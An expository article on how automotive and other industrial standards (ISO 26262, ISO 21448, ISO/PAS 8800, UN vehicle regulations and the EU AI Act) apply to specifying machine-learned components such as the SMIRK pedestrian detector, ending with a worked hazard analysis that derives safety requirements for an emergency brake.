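# Using existing industrial standards in the specification of AI systems in regulated domains

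## Standards, specifications and learned behaviour

Industrial standards are documents in which the engineers of a field agree how to design, build and check a kind of product. Developers of AI for cars, aircraft, medical devices and machinery draw safety requirements from them because these industries relied on standards long before they used machine learning. For road vehicles, the main one is ISO 26262, the functional safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose committee wrote it with electronics and hand-written software in mind. How much it can help specify a system that learned its behaviour from data depends on what such a standard contains.

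*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that automatically brakes a car when a pedestrian steps into its path. The researchers built it for a driving simulator and released it with its safety documentation. A radar tracks objects ahead. If one is less than four seconds from a collision, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which classifies whether the object is a pedestrian. Further checks reject images unlike those in the training data and physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes. The network can fail dangerously by missing a pedestrian or by detecting one who is not there. In the second case, the car brakes hard and the driver has no chance to prevent it.

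The SMIRK team set numerical performance requirements for its pedestrian detector, none of which comes from an ISO standard. Within 80 metres, the detector must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%. Within 50 metres, it may miss at most 7% of them. False detections may not exceed 0.1% per image, and in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector must not miss any pedestrian in more than one image. The team took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS, a University of York guidance document on arguing that a machine-learned component is safe, and adapted the other figures from earlier research papers. It then checked by experiment that SMIRK could reach the accuracy figure.

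The SMIRK team held a hazard analysis workshop modelled on ISO 26262 and followed the risk process of a companion standard, ISO 21448. These procedures helped the team find and judge hazards, but the team had to decide for itself how many misses were tolerable. Borg and colleagues observe that such standards set high-level requirements, while each organisation must work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. SMIRK is a research demonstrator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle, so it is weak evidence of what a manufacturer would do. But a manufacturer looking for a permitted miss rate in ISO 26262 would not find one either.

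### The basic terms

A specification is a set of testable statements that a system must satisfy. The specification of a pedestrian detector could include "misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres" but not "sees well", because no test would settle whether the detector sees well. A standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed for repeated use across an industry. It applies to every maker of a kind of product, whereas a specification usually concerns one system, so somebody has to turn the standard's general requirements into a specification for the particular system.

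In a standard, a normative requirement is a clause containing the word "shall". A developer can claim conformity only after meeting every requirement that applies. Notes and examples explain the requirements without adding to them. Many requirements involve producing a work product, which is a document or other result used as evidence, such as a hazard analysis or a test report.

A regulated domain is a field in which a product must meet certain safety requirements before anyone can legally sell or operate it. In the United States, for example, the road safety agency NHTSA has adopted a rule that requires light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. ISO cannot impose such requirements, so its standards bind a developer only where a law, a contract or a court gives them force.

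### Limits, process duties and evidence duties

The requirements in a standard or regulation can limit how the product behaves, specify how the developer must do the work, or oblige the developer to produce evidence.

Most people expect standards to set limits on behaviour. United Nations Regulation 152 on emergency braking, published in Spanish as *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2024), contains some. When a passenger car closes on another car at up to 40 km/h, the system must avoid the impact. At 60 km/h, the car may still hit the other one, but at no more than 35 km/h. The manufacturer submits a representative vehicle to a technical service, which tests it before an authority approves the vehicle type.

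Those limits apply only on a dry, level road, with sound tyres and brakes, at least 1,000 lux of light, no heavy rain, fog or snow, and an unobstructed view of the car ahead on a straight course. The drafters concede in the introduction that no system can reach the required performance in all conditions. The general clause on false alarms is even less strict, because it sets no permitted rate. The designer must avoid emergency braking where no collision is imminent and must demonstrate this in an assessment.

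Even the firm numbers apply to the whole vehicle. An engineer who knows the highest permitted impact speed still has to work out how early and how reliably the detector must recognise what is in front of the car. That depends on the brakes, the radar and anything else that could catch the detector's mistakes, so two cars could pass the same test with detectors of very different quality.

Process duties govern how the developer works. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software development techniques in the software part of the 2011 edition. Tables mark each technique as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL, a grade from A to D that sets how rigorous development must be. In the table on error handling, for example, running independent copies of a function in parallel has no recommendation at grades A and B, is recommended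 at C and is highly recommended at D. Other entries cover programming style, such as the rule against using one variable name for several things. The tables do not specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss.

Requirements to produce evidence let outsiders see the process. In ISO/PAS 8800, the recent ISO document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, the clauses on safety management, assurance arguments, deriving safety requirements and choosing technologies each end with a heading "Work products", according to the contents list in the free sample (ISO, 2024). An assurance argument is a structured case that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The paperwork is considerable. AMLAS prescribes 34 items of evidence and argument, and Borg and colleagues had to supply all of them for one component that works on simulated country roads in good weather.

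ISO 26262 consists mostly of process and evidence requirements, and its stated scope is consistent with this. In the abstract of the first edition, ISO (2011) states that the standard "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing has gone wrong. This exclusion applies even where a separate performance standard exists, as the abstract notes for brake systems and adaptive cruise control. The exclusion makes sense because ISO 26262 has to cover every safety-related electronic function in a car, and no single performance figure would suit both a steering motor and a battery monitor.

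ISO 26262 contains numerical targets for random hardware failures, but these cover electronics that break and do not apply to a working computer that misreads an image. Its hazard analysis also produces statements about what the vehicle must do, but the developer writes those statements, following the process set out in the standard.

### The family of standards

ISO 26262, published in 2011, adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable systems in any industry. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The first edition applied to series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. ISO withdrew Part 1 of that edition on 17 December 2018 in favour of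 the second edition, and a third is in preparation.

A system can cause harm without malfunctioning. A camera and its software, for example, can work exactly as built and still fail to detect a person against a low sun. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm from functional insufficiencies, which are shortcomings in a system's specification or performance. The low sun is a triggering condition, a circumstance in the world that turns such a shortcoming into hazardous behaviour. Borg and colleagues point out that a system can meet ISO 26262 and still be hazardous because it perceives its surroundings poorly. They wrote this while ISO 21448 was still a draft; ISO published it later in 2022.

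ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024. According to ISO's abstract, it covers the risk that insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of a vehicle's AI elements will cause undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle. It deals mainly with machine learning and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a form that ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists this one for revision. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page document and sells its other standards too, so public discussion of their clauses relies heavily on abstracts, samples and research papers.

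A developer may need two of these documents or all three. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) studied a neural network that estimates how much charge a car battery holds. They judged ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient because the function uses no complex sensors. A pedestrian detector that uses a camera also falls under ISO 21448. ISO 26262 applies to the vehicle function as a whole and to its conventional parts, while ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system and the trained model within it.

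### Why a data set is not a specification

A trained component is a part of a system that uses a machine-learned model to perform its function, such as the SMIRK pedestrian detector. Its developers trained a neural network, which is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, on images in which each pedestrian's position was marked. The training procedure repeatedly compared the network's outputs with the marks and adjusted the numbers to reduce the difference. The developers wrote no rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Learned behaviour is the input-output behaviour that training on data produces, whereas a programmer's written logic determines the behaviour of ordinary software.

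A network used on the road must generalise, which means giving right answers for inputs that were not in the training data. It may generalise badly if it overfits, which means that it picks up accidental details of the training images. Developers therefore hold back some images as test data and measure the error rate, the share of these images on which the network is wrong. The SMIRK team generated 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures, who crossed or walked along the road at various speeds, angles and distances. It split the images into development data, internal test data and a set for independent verification. The development data contained only three of the eight figures, two men and a woman, and did not include the child or the construction worker. The developers can therefore find out only by testing whether the detector recognises a child.

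A test only estimates a detector's error rate. If a detector misses 70 pedestrians in 1,000 independently chosen images, the measured miss rate is 7%, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from about 5.4% to 8.6%. That range is valid only if the test images resemble what the car will encounter. Salay and colleagues add that even an exact long-run error rate may differ from what a vehicle experiences over a finite period of driving, and that dangerous situations are often rare and so scarce in the data.

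An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If a detector misses exactly 7% of images, and each miss is independent of the last, it will miss two or more images out of five in about 4% of sequences. SMIRK's requirement on sequences allows 1%. If the misses come in unbroken runs, the share of failed sequences rises to 7%. A detector that only just meets the per-image requirement would therefore probably fail the sequence requirement, and whoever writes the two requirements has to notice this.

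A specification makes a claim about every input in some range. For SMIRK, that range is its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to operate: rural single-lane roads, clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. A data set, by contrast, is a finite list of inputs with their right answers. Countless input-output rules fit that list but disagree on other inputs, and training produces one of them. Getting every answer on the list right therefore does not prove that the system will be right about an image outside it.

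Salay and colleagues, building on work by Spanfelner and others, argue that using a training set in place of a specification breaks an assumption of ISO 26262. The standard's development process runs from requirements down to code, and it assumes that developers have fully specified each component's behaviour and can verify each step against the step above. A training set cannot meet this assumption because it is necessarily incomplete.

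Some requirements can still be specified for a trained component. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract, but it can be traced to a hazard. Requirements on the data can be exact. In SMIRK's data, the box drawn around each pedestrian must enclose the whole person and be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than necessary, which anyone can check. But these data requirements apply only to the images, and a network trained on flawless images can still be wrong about a new one.

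The word "pedestrian" is harder to specify. Salay and colleagues suggest that a complete specification may be impossible for perceptual categories like this, because people understand them partly through examples and only partly through rules. Some rules are available. For example, a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, so the software can discard any detection above that height. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard accept such partial specifications for perception instead of requiring complete ones. Developers then have to choose which cases a partial specification covers. SMIRK's requirements cover pedestrians in upright poses, and its developers did not design it to work for a person sitting or lying on the road.

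## How a voluntary standard becomes an obligation

When a law, a contract or a court gives legal force to a standard, the developer sometimes has to follow it exactly. More often, the developer can use an alternative if it can prove that the alternative is good enough.

### Incorporation by reference

A regulator can turn a standard into law by naming it in a rule, a practice called incorporation by reference. In the United States, the Office of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation, and its approval covers only the edition that the rule names. When the standards body publishes a new edition, the old one remains law until the agency amends its rule.

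The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has made ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in that industry, mandatory. Its Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, requires manufacturers to run a quality system that complies with the 2016 edition. The FDA also added some requirements of its own, for example on records and labelling. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans must therefore meet the "shall" clauses of ISO 13485 under federal law. An ISO certificate is neither required nor enough to establish compliance, because the FDA inspects manufacturers itself.

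A manufacturer must petition the FDA for an exemption or variance to depart from a clause. It must explain either why the device will be safe and effective without the requirement or which methods it will use instead. As with ISO 26262, no clause sets a permitted error rate.

US car makers have no such duty towards ISO 26262. Each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale. The agency tests vehicles already on the market and can order a recall if one fails or has a safety defect. The federal standards incorporate some ISO documents. The emergency braking rule, for instance, relies on ISO specifications for the dummy pedestrians in its tests. But no federal standard requires ISO 26262, so a manufacturer can ignore it without explaining why to anyone in advance. To depart from a federal standard,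 a manufacturer needs an exemption, which NHTSA can grant if, for example, the vehicle would be at least as safe overall as one that complies.

### Presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually set out in general terms what a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write a "harmonised standard". It then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as the "presumption of conformity".

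The procedure can take years. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2021 to revise the standards for its new medical device law. It issued its decision on the revised standard for aseptic processing of health care products in October 2024 (European Commission, 2024).

A manufacturer may ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then show directly that its product meets the legal requirement, and defend its method as well as its results. A manufacturer that follows the standard is presumed to comply, though an authority can rebut that presumption with evidence that the product does not meet the requirement.

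### The AI Act and the product laws

The EU AI Act uses the same mechanism. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. The European Commission explained in its request for the standards that, under Article 40, a system benefits from the presumption of conformity if it conforms to a harmonised standard with a reference in the Official Journal. If no adequate standard is available, Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself. The Act uses the term "provider" for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. A provider can depart from the common specifications too, but must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

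AI inside a product counts as high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first condition so that software serving only convenience, efficiency or user assistance is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

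Section A of Annex I to the AI Act lists the laws on medical devices, toys, lifts and other products that already rely on harmonised standards. The Act's requirements apply directly to these products, alongside the product law. A company with an AI tumour detector goes through the usual medical device assessment, during which the notified body (an independent assessor designated by a member state) also checks the AI requirements.

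Some laws in Section A let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards in full. For a product with high-risk AI, the amended Article 43 allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. The standards remain formally voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not apply one may have to pay for an outside assessment. The same paragraph of Article 43 also provides that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to choose third-party assessment. While standards are missing, whether a manufacturer can assess its own product may depend on how authorities reconcile these two provisions.

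The Omnibus is also meant to spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. Where a law in Section A already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit the matching duties in the AI Act, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The Commission must also request standards that let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and the law covering its product at the same time.

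Section B contains the laws on vehicles, aviation, railways and ships, and almost none of the AI Act applies directly to products covered by these laws. The developer of a pedestrian detector for a car has no duties under Articles 9 to 15 and gains no presumption of conformity from following an AI Act standard. The Commission must take the requirements in those articles into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Omnibus extended the same instruction to seven articles of the EU's aviation safety law. Until such rules exist, the vehicle and aviation laws alone determine what a developer must show.

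The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the machinery law has AI standards of its own, a manufacturer of AI-controlled machinery can use the AI Act's harmonised standards, and complying with them creates a presumption of conformity under the machinery law.

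### Deadlines and missing standards

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk AI because the standards were late. For AI in products under Annex I, the requirements now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. For the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A product line already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

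The Commission wanted to link the start of these duties to the readiness of the standards. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes, the legislators chose fixed dates instead. A provider must therefore comply from those dates even if it has no standard to follow.

Such a gap is quite possible. A timeline published by the Council of the European Union shows that CEN and CENELEC's delivery deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announces an exceptional shortcut. If a draft passes its public enquiry, the two organisations can publish it without the usual final vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. This saves time, but the first edition can contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

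The first result was EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that implements the standard is presumed to conform with Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

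Article 17 concerns how the provider organises its work, so the presumption does not extend to Article 15, which includes the accuracy requirement. A company with a fully compliant quality system can still produce a tumour detector that is too inaccurate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) also describes the standard as "not specific to any sector", so it contains nothing about tumours or scans.

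Other parts of the set are further behind. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal for standards, lists 18 published documents and 35 in preparation from the joint AI committee. Providers can expect less help than these numbers suggest, because the published documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

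### Type approval and the UN regulations

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a new type of car. Most of the technical rules come from UN regulations made under a 1958 treaty. Under EU law, a manufacturer whose new technology does not fit a rule can apply for an exemption. It must describe the technology, supply test results and show that the technology protects safety and the environment at least as well as the rule does.

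UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a function that steers and brakes on motorways while the driver does something else. It sets some exact limits. If another car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision exceeds

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the speed at which the two cars are closing. The first term is the time that corresponds to the distance needed to remove the speed difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for delay. At a closing speed of 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, which is a gap of roughly 12 metres. The limit applies only if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

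Regulation 157 refers to ISO 26262 outside that formula, in an annex on the audit of the manufacturer's safety work. The annex requires auditors to be competent in ISO 26262:2018 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of ISO 21448. The manufacturer must have a safety management system and analyse hazards, but it can choose its method of analysis and does not have to comply with either document. Most manufacturers still have good reason to use the ISO methods, because the auditors know them and would have to be convinced by an unfamiliar approach. The link is weaker still in Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, where a footnote gives the two documents as examples of what an authority's staff should know about risk assessment.

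Engineers can also take requirements straight from a regulation. *Integration of AI Specifications into Design Standards*, by Hussain, Caritey and colleagues, compiles numbered requirements for driverless shuttles in a French research project. Under one of them, which cites EU Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving, a remote operator may tell a shuttle that has stopped after a problem to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. That limit is easy to test. The requirement on AI components is more general. If a necessary component fails, the vehicle must still be able to reach a safe stop, and the developer has to work out which failures to consider and how to detect them.

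The newest UN regulation relies more on the manufacturer's argument than on fixed limits. WP.29, the UN's vehicle regulation forum, adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the treaty, a new regulation takes effect about six months after the UN notifies the member countries, unless more than a fifth of them object, so Regulation 185 can apply from around January 2027 at the earliest.

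WP.29 also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation with much the same duties. UN News (2026) reports that the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life and must show that its test environments, including simulations, are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal for the global regulation, the manufacturer combines simulation with track and road tests and then writes a safety case, an assurance argument for the complete driving system. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on them.

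The January 2026 draft of the UN regulation on automated driving systems sets a general benchmark, requiring the system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Gardner's *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (2026) calls the approach performance-based, while the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) stresses that the draft does not rely on explicit performance metrics. Both descriptions fit because the regulation sets a level of performance and lets the manufacturer decide how to measure it.

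This gives manufacturers more freedom but makes assessment harder. Two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same safety case, a risk the drafters evidently see. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a companion document meant to harmonise how manufacturers and authorities apply the rules. The drafters planned to submit a revised version in September 2026. A manufacturer could use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to organise much of its evidence, but it would still have to argue that the resulting system is as safe as a careful driver.

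None of this directly binds manufacturers in the United States, which belongs to a separate 1998 agreement that covers the Global Technical Regulation. Sidley notes that each country has to implement that regulation through its own rulemaking, which NHTSA handles in the United States.

### Contracts with suppliers

Car makers buy cameras, radars and much of their software from suppliers, and usually bind those suppliers to ISO 26262 through the purchase contract. The standard requires the two companies to agree on who carries out which safety activities and who delivers which work products. For a camera system, the contract might set the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), require a safety analysis from the supplier and give the car maker the right to audit the supplier. Once both companies have signed, the supplier must meet these terms, even if no law mentions ISO 26262.

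Only the customer can release the supplier from such a clause. The customer has to defend the complete vehicle to an authority or a court, so it will normally want a written reason and evidence that the alternative is as safe. A supplier of a trained component may find these difficult to provide if the contract requires techniques designed for hand-written code.

The AI Act makes part of this bargain compulsory for AI in medical devices and other Section A products. Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaches. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The duty does not cover suppliers of car parts, because vehicles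 fall under Section B.

### The state of the art in court

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the manufacturer did enough. In 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case of a driver whose side airbags had inflated without a collision after he steered onto the verge and hit a pothole. He blamed them for a stroke. The court held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible at the time of sale, as far as they are reasonable given the danger. Following industry custom is not enough, because a whole industry can lag behind what is technically possible.

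A manufacturer that departed from ISO 26262 would have to persuade a court that its own approach was at least as good, which would be hard without a comparable record of hazards and tests. Following the standard would give a manufacturer useful evidence of care, but the manufacturer could still lose if engineers already knew a better way to prevent the accident. Similarly, under US law, a vehicle's compliance with a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard does not exempt its maker from liability at common law.

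The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. If an injured person shows that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes the product was defective. ISO 26262 is not mandatory in this sense, so breaching it would not trigger the presumption. The injured person could still cite the standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done.

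### Private texts with legal effects

Critics object that private committees, on which companies can sit, write rules with the effect of law and then sell them. The EU's Court of Justice accepted part of this premise in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that swelled under a building and cracked it, and the Irish Supreme Court asked how to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court of Justice replied that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard with a reference in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the sales contract.

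If such standards are part of the law, people need to be able to read them. Public.Resource.Org, an American charity that publishes legal texts, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in consumer goods. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in March 2024, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure because citizens must be able to find out what the law requires of them and of others. It did not decide whether such standards can be subject to copyright.

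CEN and a group of national standards bodies, which had supported the Commission in court, replied that companies can choose whether to use a standard and that sales revenue pays for the system that produces standards. They said free access would leave less money for new ones. ISO and IEC, which write many of the texts that CEN and CENELEC adopt, sued the Commission later in 2024 over a decision to release some of those texts.

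The argument from choice is weak where the alternative is an expensive outside assessment, and it fails for the FDA rule, which allows no alternative without the agency's permission. The argument about money is stronger, since somebody has to pay for the committees' work, but that does not mean readers of a law should pay. Partial solutions exist. The American National Standards Institute lets people read ISO 13485 online for free but not download it. In 2023, a US appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that had been incorporated into law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

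The EU judgment has not ended the sale of harmonised standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the text of EN 18286, can be downloaded in full from its catalogue page only after purchase. Access to a finished text also doesn't reveal who shaped it. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work. The Commission can reply that it makes the final decision on legal effect. According to its *General FAQ*, it checks whether each text accurately reflects the AI Act before citing it. That is a real safeguard, but outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works if they cannot see the committee's deliberations or read the resulting standard without paying.

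ISO 26262 falls outside the 2024 judgment because it is not a harmonised standard and creates no presumption of conformity. A person injured by a car must still buy the standard, or find a library that has it, to learn what the auditors under Regulation 157 had to understand.

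## How ISO 26262 turns a hazard into requirements

Developers who follow ISO 26262 first describe a vehicle function. They then look for ways it could hurt someone, grade each risk and write a safety goal to counter it. Engineers break the safety goals down into requirements on the function, then on the technical system that performs it, and finally on the hardware and software. A trained pedestrian detector gets its safety requirements at this last step.

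### From the item to its hazards

ISO 26262 calls the vehicle function under development an "item". Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, explains that the item definition covers what the function should do, what its limits are and how it interacts with its surroundings, but not which hardware or software will perform it. An item needs at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator, so a pedestrian detector can only be part of an item.

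One example is an emergency brake in a car with a human driver. It works at speeds up to 70 km/h and brakes fully if a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver has not reacted. A camera sends 20 images a second to a trained detector, a radar measures distances, and a controller operates the brakes. All ratings and figures for this example are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

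The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts often begin with a hazard and operability study, in which they apply prompts such as "too much", "too late" or "not at all" to each function. Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020), in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*, used this method and one other on nine kinds of driver assistance for city buses and found 18 hazards at vehicle level. Two of these do not exist in cars, so a hazard list copied from a car project would have omitted them: the bus can move with its passenger door open, or stop too far from the kerb for people to get on safely.

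Using the prompts, analysts of the emergency brake identify unwanted full braking and a missed pedestrian. They do not need to know the cause yet, which could be a broken camera, a programming error or a wrong output from the network. If the detector works as built but still misses the pedestrian, the case falls under ISO 21448, though the danger to the pedestrian is the same. The analysts must also rate the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, because a planned safeguard could otherwise lower the rating that makes it necessary.

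### Severity, exposure and controllability

A hazard combined with a driving situation is a hazardous event. Analysts rate each event for severity (S), how badly it could injure someone; exposure (E), how often the situation arises; and controllability (C), how likely the driver or others at risk are to avoid the harm. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the classes in the 2011 edition:

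| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
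| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

A second table converts the ratings into an ASIL or into "quality management" (QM), which means that ordinary good engineering is enough:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
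| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the class numbers gives the same result. As Schildbach explains, a sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A lower sum, or a zero on any scale, means QM. Half of the 36 combinations in the table are rated QM, and only one is rated D.

Adding the class numbers treats one step of severity as equal to one step of exposure, although the scales don't guarantee this. The boundaries between classes are also vague. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) asks where "a few times a year" ends and "once a month or more" begins. A driver who meets snow eight times every winter fits neither class well. Crossing a railway line is rare for most vehicles, but a bus whose route includes a level crossing does it on every trip. Becker and colleagues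 found no guidance in the 2018 edition on how to rate such cases.

*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) quotes the standard's rule that analysts must choose the higher class when there is reasonable doubt. But according to Khastgir and colleagues, companies have a reason to prefer low ratings because higher ASILs make development more expensive.

### Two hazards of an emergency brake

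Suppose the car brakes fully for no reason at 70 km/h, with another car close behind. The collision could injure people severely (S2), traffic close behind is part of almost every drive (E4), and the following driver has little chance to react (C3). The sum is 9, which gives ASIL C. A motorcyclist close behind could die (S3), but the average driver meets that situation less often (E3), so the sum is again 9. If analysts decided that a fatal collision was possible on almost every drive, they would assign ASIL D. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking among its ASIL D examples.

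Now suppose the system does not brake for a pedestrian. The pedestrian could die (S3), and people step into the road ahead perhaps once a month (E3). The driver is still watching and will usually brake in time (C2). The ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. Someone might argue for C1 because drivers of older cars manage without automatic emergency braking, and that would lower the result to ASIL A.

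The team then writes a safety goal for every hazardous event rated above QM, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes. The goal for unwanted braking is that the car shall not brake fully when no collision is imminent. The goal for the missed pedestrian is that the car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path or warn the driver that it cannot. The warning helps if the system detects that the camera has broken, but not if the detector overlooks a pedestrian, because the system then has no fault to report.

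A safety goal usually needs a time limit. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) defines the fault tolerant time interval as the time between a fault and the hazardous event it leads to. The system must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval. Suppose the team decides that other drivers can cope if the car unexpectedly loses up to 10 km/h, or 2.8 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² reduces the car's speed by that much in 0.35 seconds. The team could then allow 0.2 seconds to detect a false brake command and 0.1 seconds to release the brakes.

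For the missed pedestrian, the team needs a distance. At 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s, the car needs

v² / (2a) = 19.4² / (2 × 8) ≈ 24 m

to stop. If 0.7 seconds pass between the first detection and full braking, the car travels another 14 metres. The detector therefore has to recognise the pedestrian at about 38 metres, which the team rounds up to 40.

The requirements could then look like this:

| Step | Unwanted full braking (ASIL C) | Missed pedestrian (ASIL B) |
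|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The car shall not brake fully when no collision is imminent. | The car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path or warn the driver that it cannot. |
| Functional safety requirement | The function shall brake fully only if camera and radar agree, and shall end a false braking within 0.3 s. | The function shall start braking early enough to stop before reaching the pedestrian. |
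| Technical safety requirement | The controller shall accept a brake request only after detections in four consecutive images and a matching radar echo. | The brakes shall reach full force within 0.7 s of the first detection. |
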